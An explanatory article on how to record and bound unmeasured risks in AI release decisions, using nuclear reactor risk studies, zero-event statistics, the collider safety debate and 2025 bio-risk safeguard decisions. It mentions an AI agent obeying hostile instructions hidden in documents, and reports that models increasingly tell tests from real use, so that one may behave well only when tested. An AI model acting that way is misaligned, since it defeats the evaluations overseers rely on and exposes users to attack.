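# Unmeasured risk in AI decisions: recording missing evidence and testing whether it could change the choice

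## What an unmeasured risk is, and why a blank is not a zero

An unmeasured risk is a possible harm whose likelihood or size no test, record or estimate has yet bounded. Companies that build AI systems, businesses that buy them and agencies that regulate them all make decisions with some risks unmeasured, because the systems change faster than anyone can study them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to harm. Nuclear engineers, surgeons and wildlife biologists have faced similar problems for decades, and much of the useful method comes from their fields.

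A hypothetical company is about to release an AI agent, a program that reads a customer's files and email and carries out office tasks by itself. The release form has four rows, one for each hazard, and each row should hold the probability that a customer suffers a serious incident of that kind in a given month. Tests gave 0.2% for leaked data, 0.3% for damaged files and 0.1% for unauthorised payments. The fourth hazard is that the agent obeys hostile instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document. Nobody had time to test for that, so the cell is empty. The spreadsheet skips the empty cell and shows a total of 0.6%. This is below the company's limit of 1%, so the company releases the agent.

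The sum is correct for three hazards, but the company used it for four. Counting the blank as zero was the most favourable assumption possible, and the form does not record that anyone made it. The company meant its 0.6% as a figure for residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A developer can know a residual risk quite precisely and decide to accept it, but the company had no figure for the fourth hazard on which to base that decision.

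One remedy is a missing-evidence register, which lists what has not been measured. Each entry gives the assumption made in place of the measurement, the possible range of the unmeasured item, its effect on the decision and who is responsible for it. "Missing-evidence register" is a descriptive term, not the title of an established standard. It covers records with other names, such as assumption lists, statements of scope and lists of defeaters (reasons that, if true, would undermine a claim in a safety argument).

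### Kinds of uncertainty, and kinds of gap

Nuclear engineers have standard terms for what can be wrong with a total like this one. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a reactor accident will happen from the chains of failures that could lead to it. It divides the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, as opposed to chance, into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input, such as how often a component fails. Model uncertainty arises where experts have several ways to represent something and don't agree on which is right, such as how the seals of a coolant pump fail after a loss of cooling. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether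 an analysis has left out hazards or pathways that matter.

All of them appear in the release form. The 0.3% for damaged files came from a limited number of tests, so the true value might be 0.2% or 0.5%. Adding the rows is a small model, and a doubtful one if a single attack can both leak data and trigger a payment. The empty cell and any fifth hazard left off the form are both matters of completeness.

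Drouin and colleagues treat known omissions differently from unknown ones. When analysts know what is missing, as when a plant's study leaves out earthquakes, they can extend the study or run a bounding calculation to show that the missing piece is too small to matter. No calculation can cover failures that nobody has thought of, so for these the guidance relies on safety margins, layered defences and monitoring after the decision. A register has the same limit, because people can enter only the hazards they have thought of, such as the hidden-instruction hazard.

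The reason for a gap matters as well as its size. Suppose the company collects 1,000 monthly customer logs, finds no incident in 900 of them and cannot open the other 100. If a storage fault destroyed those 100 regardless of what they contained, they are missing at random, and the company can use the 900 to estimate what the others contained. (Statisticians also use the term when the loss depends on something on record, such as the size of the customer, as long as it does not further depend on the lost contents.) But an attacker who got in through a hidden instruction might also have wiped the log. The logs would then be missing not at random, which means that their absence is related to what they would have shown, and the company could not use the 900 clean ones to estimate the rest. It could still calculate a worst-case bound by giving every missing value the least favourable value it could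 have. Here that is 100 incidents in 1,000 logs, or 10%, whereas ignoring the gap would give a rate of zero.

### What a record without incidents can establish

Suppose all the logs are intact and reviewers find no incident in *n* customer-months. If the months are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of this record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, at a time when keyhole surgery teams were claiming no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct has shown that the rate is probably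 below 3%, which could still mean many cut ducts over a career.

The formula holds only if every incident would have come to light, which is not true at a wind farm. Staff search the ground for birds and bats that the turbines have killed, but some carcasses fall where nobody looks, scavengers take others, and searchers miss some of the rest. *Evidence of Absence software* (Dalthorp, Huso and colleagues, 2014) describes a program built for this case. A count of zero is convincing evidence of few deaths if searchers find nearly every carcass, but it is compatible with many deaths if they find only a small share.

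If incidents occur at a true rate *p* and reviewers notice each one with probability *d*, they notice incidents at a rate of *pd*. After *n* customer-months with no noticed incidents, the upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 3/(*nd*). For 1,000 such months, the bound is 0.3% if reviewers catch every incident, 0.6% if they catch half, and 3% if they catch a tenth. If they could not have noticed any incidents, *d* is zero and the record sets no upper bound, however many months it covers.

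So the detection probability, *d*, needs measuring too, and a low value is hard to work with. *Estimating Wind-Turbine Caused Bird and Bat Fatality when Zero Carcasses are Observed* found that when *d* was below about 0.15, the upper limit on deaths clearly depended on how precisely the biologists knew *d* and what they had assumed about deaths beforehand. Above about 0.45, neither made much difference. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, *d* is close to zero for the conduct the testers most want to find, and more tests of the same kind do not help.

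The trials also have to be independent, which is doubtful for hidden instructions. An attacker who discovers a wording that works can send it to every customer in the same week. A thousand months without an incident before that discovery are therefore much weaker evidence of low risk than the formula implies.

A clean test record is evidence that a hazard is absent unless the tests had no chance of catching it, so the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly true only in that case. The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a clean record if the hazard is absent divided by the probability of a clean record if it is present. If *D* is the chance that the whole test programme would have caught an existing hazard, and we ignore false alarms, the ratio is 1/(1 − *D*). When *D* is 95%, the ratio is 20, and a clean record lowers a 20% initial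 probability of the hazard to about 1%. When *D* is 10%, the ratio is about 1.1, and the same 20% falls only to about 18%.

Philosophers have tried to defend the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Elliott Sober reads it as a claim that absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence. Strevens (2008), replying to Sober in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, reads it as a claim that absence of evidence is usually not *objective* evidence, the kind that rests on likelihoods with an objective footing. Under either reading, somebody should plant known failures in the test material for a release decision and count how many the testers find, so that *D* is a measurement rather than an impression.

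### The decision threshold

After bounding the rate, we still have to decide what to do. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) sets out a simple rule that weather forecasters have for this step. Suppose someone will lose an amount L if a storm comes but can avoid the loss by spending C on precautions. Without precautions, the average loss is *p*L, where *p* is the probability of the storm. Precautions are therefore worth buying when *p*L exceeds C, that is, when *p* exceeds C/L. If precautions cost a tenth of the loss, they are worth buying once the forecast probability passes 10%, well before a storm becomes more likely than not. C/L is the decision threshold, the level of risk at which the preferred choice changes.

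The company's limit of 1% could have come from such a calculation. If having a person approve everything the agent sends out costs $200 per customer per month, and a serious incident costs $20,000, then C/L is 1%. The rule assumes that this precaution prevents every incident. If approval stops only half of them, the same $200 provides half as much protection, so the threshold rises to 2%.

The three measured hazards add up to 0.6% and the limit is 1%, so the decision changes if the unmeasured fourth exceeds 0.4%. That is its switch point, the value of one uncertain input at which the decision would change. The company can calculate it without knowing anything about hidden instructions. Economists do the same with costs and benefits that they cannot price. A glossary from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, defines threshold or break-even analysis as estimating the smallest value of the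 unquantified benefits that would cover the unquantified costs. Finding a switch point is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs or assumptions of an estimate to see how much the result or the decision changes. Models with many inputs need more formal measures.

Palmer and Richardson note that the loss may include human suffering, but the rule works only if someone is willing to put a number on that suffering. When the harm is very large, the threshold probability is tiny. A precaution that costs $1 million against a loss of $10 billion is worth its cost at any probability above one in 10,000. The 3/n formula gives an upper bound that low only after 30,000 independent trials without an incident, all perfectly observed.

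### Four steps and one register entry

These pieces form a four-step test: listing the unknown, setting bounds on it, checking whether any value in that range crosses the threshold, and then acting, testing or accepting the risk.

For the agent, listing means writing "not tested" in the fourth row. To bound the hazard, the company goes back to a pilot of 1,000 customer-months, in which reviewers found no hidden-instruction incident. Staff then plant 40 staged incidents in the logs, and the reviewers catch 20. With *d* at one half, the upper bound is 3/(1,000 × 0.5), or 0.6%. The total risk lies somewhere between 0.6% and 1.2%, so the range crosses the 1% threshold and the decision depends on the unknown. (Forty staged incidents pin *d* down only loosely. It could be as low as a third, which would put the bound near 0.9%.)

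If the whole range had been below 1%, the company could have accepted the risk and recorded why, and if it had all been above 1%, the company should have required human approval at once. Because the range includes 1%, the sensible course depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning an unknown before deciding. Suppose the security team thinks there is a one in four chance that the true rate is 0.6%, and that otherwise it is close to zero. The working estimate is then 0.15% and the total 0.75%, which favours release without approval at an expected cost of $150 per customer-month. If the true rate is 0.6%, the total is 1.2%, and release without approval costs $240 when approval would have cost $200. Knowing the rate would therefore save $40 in one case out of four, an average of $10 per customer-month, or $600,000 a year for 5,000 customers. That is an upper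 limit, since no test gives a perfect answer, but it would pay for a good deal of testing.

The register entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is unmeasured | How often, per customer-month, the agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in a document and causes a serious incident |
| Why | The test environment held only harmless documents, and the team had no time to write hostile ones |
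| Assumption used | Zero in the first version of the form, through a blank cell; now 0.15%, the security team's judgement |
| Range | 0 to 0.6%, from 1,000 customer-months without a known incident and a detection rate of one half |
| Switch point | 0.4%, with the other three hazards at 0.6% in total and the threshold at 1% |
| Effect on the decision | Release without human approval is the better choice below the switch point and the worse one above it |
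| Owner | Head of security testing |
| Review trigger | 1,500 customer-months without an incident, which would bring the bound down to 0.4%; or a first incident, a new model version, or access to the open web |

The entry keeps the range apart from the working estimate because an upper bound makes a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds chosen to be conservative can backfire when used in a later decision calculation: "It is better to be candid than conservative." It recommends instead stating a full probability distribution that draws on everything known about the hazard. Default distributions meant to represent no prior knowledge are a weak substitute because they can give different estimates. After 1,000 trials with no event, one common default gives an average rate of 0.1% and another gives 0.05%.

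*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding upper bounds together compounds their pessimism. If the company had seen no incident of any of the four kinds in 1,000 fully observed months, four separate bounds of 0.3% would add up to 1.2% and exceed the limit. Treating the same record as 1,000 months with no incident of any kind gives a bound of 0.3% on the total. Upper bounds are useful for testing whether an unknown could change the decision, but they are a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

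### When the argument behind the number may be wrong

For the largest harms nobody can run enough trials, and the case for safety has to rest on an argument that ends in a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far anyone should believe such a number. They were writing during the public dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some critics feared would create a black hole that could consume the Earth. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, has given its probability on the condition that the report's own reasoning is sound. The figure a decision-maker needs has two terms:

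P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The upright bar means "given that". In the example, the report's argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The first term is then just under the report's figure of one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the calculation to cut the report's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

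Error rates in other fields offer a rough check on the guess of one in a thousand for a serious flaw. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE retract about 6 in 100,000 papers, but Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model that puts the rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got the same scrutiny as the top ones. Studies of hospitals imply wrong doses in 1 to 2% of drug administrations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription. None of these figures measures how often a physics safety report is wrong, and Ord and colleagues concede that risk analysts are probably more careful than staff on a busy hospital ward. Still, the figures make an error rate anywhere near one in a billion hard to believe.

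Mistakes also happen in hard science when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. A calculation for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

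The second term matters only when the first is very small. On the release form, the same correction would change a risk of 0.6% to 0.5995%, a difference the company could ignore. The second term becomes important when someone claims a probability far below any plausible rate of human error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a 2008 safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

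Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary estimate might just as well have made the risk look too high as too low. But when the estimate starts close to zero, there is almost no room below it, so doubt can only push it up. Still, a flawed argument for safety does not have to conceal a danger. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a real gap in the safety case for the Long Island machine, which had by then been running for five years. The case relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence because nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. When they repaired the argument, the risk came out below one in a trillion per year.

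The harder objection is that the flawed-argument term is a guess. Nobody has data on how likely a global catastrophe is when a physics paper contains a mistake, and a critic could block any project by choosing a large enough number. Ord and colleagues admit that there is "very little idea" of the right value, so they work backwards from a tolerable level of risk. If society would tolerate, for illustration, 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion lives at stake the flawed-argument term must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is seriously wrong, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. This threshold is a switch point, and Ord and colleagues leave it to the collider's defenders to explain why the true value lies below it.

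That shifts the burden of proof but doesn't supply the number. A better starting point for the number is the probability one would have assigned without the argument. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with a lottery. A model of the draw may be badly mistaken, and the lottery may even be fixed, but there is no more reason to think it is fixed in favour of one player, Bob, than of any other, so doubt about the model doesn't change Bob's chances. Ord and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, arguing that without a plausible mechanism for catastrophe, not dropping it is just as suspect. Where a plausible mechanism exists but there is no track record, the number is still a guess and should be recorded in the register as one.

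A second, independent argument can shrink the flawed-argument term. The 2008 collider analysis by Mangano and Steven Giddings had three layers. Several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have left similar ones trapped in the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three layers would have to fail for the danger to be real. Ord and colleagues thought this much stronger than any single argument, but still wanted more work on the remaining doubt.

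They also applied the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the report's one-in-a-billion estimate still rises a hundredfold, to about one in 10 million.

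## Nuclear reactors: accidents left out of the risk studies

Reactor engineers faced their own version of the empty row in the 1970s, when they tried to put a probability on an accident that had never happened. A US government report of 1957 had estimated how much harm a large reactor accident could do, but at that time nobody expected to be able to say how likely one was. By 1972, as Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts, the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try. The result, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is better known by its report number, WASH-1400. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had taken over reactor regulation in January of that year.)

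Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one mishap, such as a broken pipe, and follows it forward, branching on whether each safeguard works, such as the emergency pump or the containment building. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backward to its causes. If water can flow through either of two parallel valves, both must close before the flow stops. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of closing, the chance of losing the flow is 1 in 10,000. If the valves sit one behind the other, either can stop the flow, and the chance is about 2 in 100. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path through the event tree, then added the results for the paths that ended in a melted core.

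WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5. Operating experience alone could not have supported a figure that low. By 1978 the largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 per year by the 3/n formula. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and that difference came entirely from its event trees and fault trees. If the trees left out an important accident path, the operating record was far too short to reveal it.

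### What the Lewis review found

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. It included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no side. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low. But they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated" and that the factor of 5 was too small, though they had no better number.

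They found that the study overstated the risk by giving operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. It also understated the risk by giving little attention to common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards together. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in 100 will all fail together one time in a million. But if a single fire can disable all three, the chance of losing them all is at least the chance of that fire.

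On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final WASH-1400 report, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire among the cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several supposedly independent safety systems, partly because the plant had violated the rules on keeping their cables apart. After five and a half hours the operators lost the use of the last four of eleven relief valves and could no longer keep the pressure down. The only pump still adding water was meant for another job and was too small for the long run. The operators repaired the valves in time. Yet a reader of WASH-1400 would not have identified fire as an important way for an accident to begin.

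*Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (NRC, 1975), an appendix to the study, calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. Lewis and colleagues thought the method uncritical. It treated the moment at which the last four valves failed as random, and so gave a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner, when the reactor was boiling off water faster. But the valves ran on compressed air and stopped when the air ran out. The reviewers remarked that the same reasoning would give a car that had just gone 250 miles on one tank a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

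Nobody had a sound figure for the chance that such a fire would cause a melt, and the total risk depends heavily on it. If the chance is 1 in 300, one such fire in about 300 reactor-years adds about 1 in 90,000 to the yearly risk of a melt, or roughly a fifth of the study's total. If the true chance was 1 in 30, fire alone would add about 1 in 9,000, about twice the total.

Linked failures were also hard to estimate for a reactor that fails to shut down on demand. The study's upper and lower bounds on common-cause failure differed by a factor of a million. The analysts took the geometric mean, which put their estimate a thousand times below the upper bound, although the lower bound had no bearing on the real probability. Lewis and colleagues called this practice "most deplorable". The analysts had also used it for earthquakes and concluded that they added little risk, even though an earthquake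 shakes every system in the plant at once. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that earthquakes, fires or accidents started by people were negligible. They accepted one deliberate omission, sabotage, because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence.

No analyst can list every possible accident, so the review's standard was only reasonable assurance that the omitted ones add little to the overall risk. An omission was significant if it would at least double that risk. The seven members disagreed about whether WASH-1400 met this standard. Some thought that unknown accident sequences would add at most a small multiple, because several hundred reactor-years of operation should by then have produced warning incidents. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the members, questioned whether applying the method to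 such a complex machine could give anyone confidence that the total risk was well below what experience had already established.

The study's defenders also found its error bounds too narrow. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., compared the review with earlier critiques from the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. So an estimate can err on the side of caution and still be far less precise than its error bars imply.

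### Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which the review had found was soothing in tone and left out much of the uncertainty. It also said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. According to an NRC history, the Commission told its staff to use probabilistic methods with caution, and one senior official recalled "a chilling effect on the staff".

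Two months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had named small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. The NRC had paid too little attention to the study's ranking of the dangers, which was the part that held up best.

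The accident gave less support to the study's total estimate of core melt frequency. If the large reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years, an estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies a 2% chance of a core melt in that time. At the top of the study's stated range, 1 in 4,000, the chance is about 10%. One accident is not enough to establish a frequency, and this was a partial melt at a plant of a different make from the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed in detail. Still, the accident is more consistent with the review's view that the range was too narrow than with the range itself.

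### The later guidance, step by step

The NRC later built probabilistic methods into its regulation and needed a procedure for showing that omissions were small. It issued one, NUREG-1855, in 2009. Drouin and colleagues wrote the current version, Revision 1, in 2017. The NRC's web page for *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs*, updated in August 2026, lists no later version. The procedure has seven stages, lettered A to G, including one each for parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

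A plant operator who wants to make a change first checks that the guidance suits the decision (stage A), then works out which hazards the change could affect and whether the plant's risk study covers them (stage B). Suppose the operator wants to replace an earthquake-proof component with an ordinary one that is otherwise just as reliable. Only the study's earthquake analysis matters for that decision. If the study lacks one, the operator can add it, narrow the request so that the gap no longer matters, or try to show that the earthquake risk is too small to affect the decision.

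That attempt is stage C, which deals with completeness. Some hazards can be ruled out without calculation, such as an avalanche in the middle of a desert. But an operator may not dismiss a hazard merely because the plant meets its design rules for it, since the remaining risk can still be too large to ignore. For other hazards, the guidance allows progressively less pessimistic calculations. A bounding calculation uses the worst credible outcome and the highest credible frequency, for example by assuming that every fire in a room destroys everything in it and that no sprinkler works. A conservative calculation also errs on the high side, but with less extreme assumptions. If neither puts the risk below the cut-off, the operator can analyse the hazard realistically but in limited detail. A hazard that still matters after that needs a proper model, built to an NRC-endorsed standard where one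 exists.

Under the guidance's strict cut-offs, an operator can drop any initiating event with an average frequency below 1 in 100 million per year. For fire, an operator can drop a compartment if it adds less than 1 in 10 million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than 1 in 100 million per year to the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity. Together, the dropped compartments should also account for less than 5% of the plant's total fire risk. Without this cap, an analyst could split one large risk into many small ones and drop them all. The guidance also warns against testing only the extreme case, because the largest conceivable flood may be too rare to add much risk while a once-a-century flood still endangers the plant.

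Stage D covers parameter uncertainty, which can raise the estimate itself. Suppose analysts are estimating the probability that two identical valves both fail, and they think each valve's failure probability is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with even odds. Because the valves are the same model, they share whichever probability is true. The correct estimate is therefore the average of the two squared probabilities, about 1.8 in 10,000. Squaring the average probability of 1% would give only 1 in 10,000.

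Stage E deals with model uncertainty. The operator lists the assumptions behind the study and identifies those that are relevant to the decision. An assumption counts as "key" if a credible alternative to it could change whether the plant meets the limit, so the same assumption about pump seals may be key for one request and irrelevant to another. If a published, peer-reviewed and widely adopted model already covers the point, the operator may use it without testing alternatives.

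In stage F, the operator addresses anything that could still push the result past the limit by refining the analysis, narrowing the request, or adding safeguards and monitoring. NRC staff then review the case in stage G, and they expect more justification the closer the result is to the limit.

### A worked example

Suppose a study that does not cover fire estimates a plant's core-damage frequency at 2 in 100,000 per year, and the limit is 10 in 100,000. The operator can leave fire out of the decision only by showing that it adds less than 8 in 100,000 per year.

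Fire records from similar plants might support an estimate of at most one serious fire near the safety cables every 1,000 years. A bounding calculation that assumes every such fire damages the core gives up to 100 core damage events per 100,000 years, more than twelve times the margin left under the limit. The plant may still be safe, but this bound is too crude to prove it.

The operator then accounts for a backup cooling system whose cables run through another part of the building. If the backup fails in at most 5% of these fires, fire adds at most 5 in 100,000 and the total is at most 7 in 100,000, which is within the limit. The switch point for the backup is a failure rate of 8%, at which the total would reach the limit.

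The 5% figure depends on the two sets of cables being separate. If some of them share a tray, as at Browns Ferry, the backup might fail in 30% of fires. Fire would then add 30 in 100,000, putting the plant far over the limit. Someone should therefore inspect the cables before relying on the 5% figure.

All the omitted hazards together must stay below 8 in 100,000. Suppose the study had also left out earthquakes, and a similar calculation put them at no more than 4 in 100,000. Fire at 5 and earthquakes at 4 are each below 8, but adding them to the original 2 gives 11, so the operator can no longer show that the plant meets the limit.

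### What carries over to AI

Drouin and colleagues expect their principles to apply to other kinds of facility. The subtraction needs a numerical limit but nothing specific to reactors, and the same calculation gave the office agent in the release example a switch point of 0.4%. The rule about sums also applies to AI, so a developer who dismisses ten hazards as individually small should add them up. For each doubtful modelling choice, the guidance asks for a record of the part of the study it affects, the assumption used, its effect on the result, and whether it leans towards caution. A missing-evidence register holds much the same information.

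The numbers in the trees are harder to transfer to AI. Rasmussen's team could borrow failure rates for valves and pumps from other industries, but Lewis and colleagues still found the data thin. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and few methods for estimating its risks are accepted widely enough to count as consensus models. Reactors also stay much the same for decades, and the guidance expects engineers to walk through the plant and confirm that it matches the study. AI developers may replace a model within months, and it is uncertain how well the old model's failure record predicts the new one's failures.

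The largest difference is that some AI hazards involve an opponent. Attackers seek out untested weaknesses, whereas earthquakes do not become more frequent at plants whose analysts overlooked them. The rarity of an attack so far is therefore a poor reason to drop it from the analysis. WASH-1400 could leave out sabotage because it set out to estimate the risk of accidents, and the NRC addressed sabotage separately through security standards. The company with the office agent cannot separate accidents from attacks in this way, because the hazard in its fourth row is an attack.

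## Release decisions when tests could not rule out help with biological weapons

Under the NRC's guidance, a reactor operator who cannot show that an omitted hazard is small has to narrow the request or add safeguards. AI developers also need a default for when they cannot determine from tests whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. They can release the model with ordinary safeguards until somebody shows that it is dangerous, or with stronger safeguards until somebody shows that it is not. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both chose the second option.

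### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, allowed the company to release a model if the model's capabilities were sufficiently far from a set of danger thresholds or if stronger safeguards were in place. Without evidence that a model was far enough from the thresholds, the company could therefore still release it, but only with the stronger safeguards.

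The threshold in May 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below this threshold. It could not say the same of Claude Opus 4, so it switched on the stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards without having decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

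The least clear-cut result came from a planning exercise. In the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release, Anthropic described groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Outside graders gave the internet-only group an average score of 25% and the group with the model 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic's threat analysis treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. All the participants made critical errors.

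The model's result was on the acceptable side of the line, but Anthropic called it too close to rule out the capability. That judgment is reasonable because each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the internet group's true average were 22.5% instead of 25%, a difference of less than a fifth of that margin, the ratio would reach the line of 2.8. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 1.70 times the internet group's average and kept the ordinary safeguards.

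Other tests gave mixed results. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Claude Opus 4 for three days reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 knowledge questions, well below the 27 that would have caused concern. A virology test could no longer rule out the danger because even the previous model had scored above the average expert. Anthropic was also unsure how a better plan on paper would affect real-world success, which may depend more on hands-on skill than on knowledge. More planning exercises of the same kind would not have resolved that uncertainty.

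The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for the first eleven months. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's protections) and added security controls against theft of the model. Its announcement said that acting early would let it develop and refine the safeguards before it needed them. Anthropic kept the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

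OpenAI made a similar decision that summer. Its framework defines "High" capability in biology and chemistry as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the reasoning version of GPT-5 met this definition, but was treating the model as High as a precaution, which activated extra safeguards. It had already classified ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks by itself, as High.

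### How likely the danger has to be

Without definitive evidence, the chance that a model can help with biological weapons could be 5% or 60%. Whether that difference matters to the release decision depends on the threshold C/L, where C is the cost of a precaution and L is the loss it would prevent.

Some invented figures show how low the threshold can be. Safeguards cost $50 million a year, a biological attack would cost $100 billion, and the safeguards would stop half of the attacks that the model would otherwise make possible. They are then worth their cost if the yearly probability of such an attack exceeds

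$50 million / (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.1%.

That probability is the chance *q* that the model has the dangerous capability, multiplied by the chance *r* that, if it does, somebody uses it within the year for an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If *r* is 1%, the switch point for *q* is 10%. A developer who thinks it 80% likely that the model lacks the capability puts *q* at 20%, and so should still pay for the safeguards.

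By the same calculation, the safeguards are not worth using if *r* is 0.05%, even when the model certainly has the capability. Capability tests provide evidence only about *q*, and nobody has a good estimate of *r*. Attempts do occur. Anthropic (2026) included biological misuse among the activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and a news story carried by the radio station WDBO described unnamed actors who had sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons. But a count of blocked attempts does not show what share would have ended in an attack, so *q* and *r* need separate entries in a missing-evidence register.

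### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on *q* for the models of 2025 comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

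The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is that wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With *D* at 0.36, the formula for a clean test record, 1/(1 − *D*), gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Someone who began with a 50% belief that AI doubles the odds should lower it to about 39% after learning only that the trial found no significant difference. The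 full counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because the AI group did slightly worse.

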